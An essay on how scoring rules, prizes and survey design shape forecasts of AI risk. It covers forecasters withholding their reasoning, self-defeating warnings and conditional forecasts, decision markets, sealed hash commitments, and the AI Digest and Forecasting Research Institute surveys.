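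Contribution measures favour novelty because they give no credit for repeating a warning that the group has already taken into account, although a minister may need to hear it from ten people before acting. Measures that depend on the order of forecasts also invite disputes over who was first. If Ana publishes a 60% forecast and Ben points to an old comment in which he called the same accident "likely", somebody has to decide whether "likely" was a forecast. A similar case has already come up in the argument over Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, where two of its critics can claim credit for spotting the same weakness.

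### Do competing forecasters keep their reasons to themselves?

None of the three scores measures the quality of a forecaster's reasons. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* argues that these reasons are often more valuable than the final numbers, and that current incentives lose most of that value. The post also promotes a forecasting system built around explanations, so it has a stake in this conclusion. Still, the point is especially strong for AI risk, because a regulator can do much more with a reason such as "companies can't tell when a model is hiding an ability" than with "12%".

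Sempere and Lawsen found that the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus commented on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they forecast, with a median of 9%. Sempere and Lawsen suspect that the rates would be higher if commenting didn't help rivals. That is plausible, but busy forecasters may lack the time to comment on thousands of questions, and the one who commented on 60% still made the top ten. A better test would compare the same people's comments on questions with and without prize money. The best direct evidence is still the highly ranked forecaster who admitted commenting less to avoid helping rivals.

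Metaculus's Forecasting AI Progress tournament, which offered $50,000, ran into the same difficulty. After a quiet first round, its organizers required every participant to publish at least three comments. A rule like this can produce comments, but participants still knew that sharing a real insight would reduce their expected winnings. Sempere and Lawsen add that the problem may grow over time, because people who share help those who don't, and the secretive ones then rise in the rankings. But a forecaster who explains her reasoning may also learn from people who point out its flaws.

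### Warnings that defeat themselves

Suppose Ana announces in 2027 that there is a 60% chance of an AI agent causing a billion dollars of damage by the end of 2029. Governments believe her and make companies tighten their controls, and no such accident happens. Her log score is −0.916, while somebody who said 5% all along gets −0.051. She would also lose whatever she had bet on the accident in a market, and a contribution measure would show that she moved the group's forecast away from the outcome.

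*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an extreme example. Policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast of 90% then leads to few cases and a forecast of 10% leads to many, so no forecast can be right. This is sometimes called the prophet's dilemma.

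If people respond only partly to a warning, there is usually an honest forecast that is still accurate after they respond, but ordinary proper scores don't reward it. Suppose the risk of Ana's accident would be 40% without any warning, and every ten points in her published forecast take five points off the risk. She should publish 27%, because publishing that number lowers the risk to 27%. But her best expected log score comes from publishing 32%, because this lowers the risk to 24%, and a less likely accident is easier to predict.

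Here the score encourages a slightly exaggerated warning, which may do no harm. If the risk without a warning were 95%, the score would instead encourage an understated warning. The honest forecast would be 63%, but Ana would score better by publishing 60%, because the weaker warning would leave the risk at 65% and so make the accident more predictable.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations of a simple model in which such errors often exceeded 5–10%. It also shows that an organizer can make the errors as small as desired on yes-or-no questions if there is a limit to how much a forecast can affect the outcome. This is impossible for questions with more than two possible answers.

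Even an honest 27% could mislead people. The figure assumes that they will respond to it, so it will be too low if they take it as reassurance and do nothing. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* therefore recommends conditional forecasts. Ana could say that the accident has a 60% chance if governments take no further action and a 10% chance if they require tighter controls. If governments require tighter controls and the accident doesn't happen, she is scored on the 10% and gets −0.105.

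Boeken and colleagues show that this solves the problem in the Covid example. A forecaster who predicts many cases without distancing and few with it is right about both. The method works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it is conditional on. That may not be true of AI forecasts. An alarming forecast could convince investors that the technology is powerful and speed up its development even if governments do nothing, so the 60% for "no further action" would depend on what Ana publishes. She could add conditions, such as how much companies spend, but each one makes the forecast harder to use.

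Some Covid forecasters avoided the problem by forecasting only a short way ahead, before any new policy could have much effect. Such short-range forecasts are less useful for AI risk, since the main purpose of an early warning is to leave time to change the outcome.

### Nobody sees what would have happened otherwise

If governments act on Ana's warning, nobody can test her 60% forecast for what happens if they don't. She could have said 99% and received the same score.

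This also lets her steer the decision. Suppose she believes a serious accident has a 50% chance under a licensing law and a 90% chance under a voluntary code, and that the government will choose whichever looks safer. If she reports both honestly, the government chooses licensing and her expected log score is −0.693. If she instead reports 95% for licensing, it chooses the voluntary code and her expected score rises to −0.325, because an accident with a 90% chance is easier to forecast than one with a 50% chance. Wang and Pfeiffer note that when a decision-maker always takes the best-looking option, no scoring rule reliably fixes this.

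The standard remedy is to leave the decision partly to chance. The government might choose the worse-looking option one time in 20, and divide each forecaster's score by the probability of the option it chose. A score on the unlikely option would then count 20 times. Ana's expected payment would no longer depend on which option the government chose, so she would do best to be honest about both. But *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the decision-maker must sometimes choose the option that is forecast to be worse. A company might accept that when choosing between two advertisements, but no government should accept it when the decision could lead to a catastrophe.

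That paper's alternative is to ask for forecasts of a proxy and then choose the option that looks best. For AI, the proxy might be the result of a safety test that will take place whichever law passes, though the forecasts would be only as useful as the test. When one country adopts a rule and its neighbour doesn't, comparing the two could help with forecasts of fraud or job losses, but not with forecasts of an accident that would affect both countries.

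Many people who forecast AI risk also care which policy wins. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules that keep such experts honest. This is hard because the reward for accuracy has to outweigh what an expert would gain by swaying the decision. An employee of an AI company could own shares worth far more than any forecasting prize, and a campaigner may care more about the law than about money.

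Boeken and colleagues discuss another approach, which pays the forecaster partly according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker and adds a proper score. Ana would earn more if her warning prevented an accident, but so would someone whose warning was groundless, as long as the precautions were cheap. This would give forecasters a good reason to warn people, but their payments would be poor evidence of who could see the danger.

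### What can a private forecast earn?

Some people keep an early view to themselves because they fear how others will act on it. For this reason, the speakers at the private 2018 talk recalled in the Open Philanthropy dispute asked for secrecy about short AI timelines.

This is one person's memory of unnamed speakers, so it can't show how common such secrecy was. The worry was reasonable, since a forecast that powerful AI is near also encourages people to invest in it. But secrecy kept outsiders from preparing for short timelines or pointing out mistakes in the reasoning. Another participant in the dispute argued that people who expect AI soon should say so loudly, so that others can respond urgently enough and the forecasters can be corrected if they are wrong. The case for secrecy about dates has also weakened because leaders of AI companies now announce short timelines. The case for secrecy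 is stronger when a forecast would reveal how to do something dangerous.

A private forecast earns nothing from a time-averaged score, and a contribution measure can't credit someone for information that the group never received. A forecaster could trade on a private view, but the trade would move the price and reveal some of what she believed.

A dated, sealed record would let Ana claim part of the credit later. She could write down "60% by the end of 2030", add a long string of random characters, and put the text through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. She would post the fingerprint today and publish the text in 2031, when anyone could check that the two match. Without the random characters, a rival could try every whole-number percentage until one matched the fingerprint. Readers have only Toby Ord's word for the eight median dates he reported from 2017,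 but anyone could have verified them if he had posted a fingerprint that year.

The obvious way to cheat is to seal ten forecasts that name ten different years and open only the right one. A registrar could prevent this by accepting one sealed forecast per person on each question and opening them all on a date fixed in advance. Without a registrar, readers should assume that any forecast left unopened was wrong.

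Sealing also keeps a forecast from making itself wrong, because nobody can react to a number they haven't seen. Ana could publish her conditional forecasts, so that governments know what tighter controls would achieve, and seal her overall probability of an accident. The sealed probability could account for how she expects governments to respond, and under an ordinary log score she would expect to do best by reporting it honestly. Once opened, it would be good evidence of skill, but it shouldn't earn her credit for warning people, because nobody else could see it before then.

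### What do current AI surveys reward?

The annual survey by the website AI Digest is a good source of checkable claims. The 2025 survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*), so anyone who cared about the overall ranking had a reason to wait for up to seven more weeks of news. The AI Futures Project's separate ranks for entries before and after o3 partly correct for this. A window of a few days would remove most of the advantage of waiting.

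The survey doesn't reward giving reasons either. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the 421 respondents gave only 33 explanations of their revenue forecasts. The survey also doesn't score revisions made later in the year, but it does make public self-correction easier. Cotra entered her forecasts on 13 December 2024 and later reviewed them on Planned Obsolescence, reporting that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. The dated entry kept her from remembering her forecasts as more accurate than they were.

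One-year questions also leave out catastrophe. The survey used OpenAI's risk ratings as a substitute, so respondents had to predict what the company would disclose as well as how dangerous its models would become. One of the four risk questions never got an answer because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of categories.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel encourages more of the five behaviours. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, who receive about $167 for each survey they complete, regardless of accuracy. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy, measured by proper scores, and for the best explanations. It keeps the criteria for judging explanations secret so that people can't write to please the judges. Answering a question never reduces anyone's chance of a prize, so the experts have no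 reason to avoid hard questions.

In the first three surveys, experts wrote explanations totaling more than 460,000 words, an average of 92 words each. AI Digest had only 33 explanations, but the panel asks for reasons on every question and its members agreed to spend more time. Pay may not be the main reason the experts wrote so much. Superforecasters received half as much per survey, yet 47% of their explanations exceeded 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'.

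Prizes could still distort the forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues observe that outside laboratories, organizers rarely pay people their proper scores and usually rank them instead. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge the risk of exaggeration but have not yet published the full formula for their prizes, so it is hard to say how strongly the prizes encourage it.

The panel does little to reward quick correction. The institute plans to ask its recurring questions once a year, so an expert who changes her mind in February may have nowhere to record it until the autumn. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that asking the same people repeatedly may show who responds best to new evidence. Identifying those people from one answer a year would take a great many questions.

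The panel may also miss early information from the people most likely to have it. Several members decline questions because they have inside knowledge. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents, perhaps because of confidentiality or because $2,000 a year means little to them. If their employers allowed it, the institute could let them submit sealed forecasts and open these once the information was public.

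For questions that no data can settle, the institute plans to use the panel's own later judgement or to score people against one another's forecasts. One early question asks what share of panellists will say in 2030 that AI progress best matches a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, a forecast of the panel's votes that can easily be mistaken for the probability of rapid progress. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the share choosing "rapid" is then 34%. Asking for her own probability as well, even without a prize, would show whether she expects faster progress or just expects her colleagues to misjudge it.
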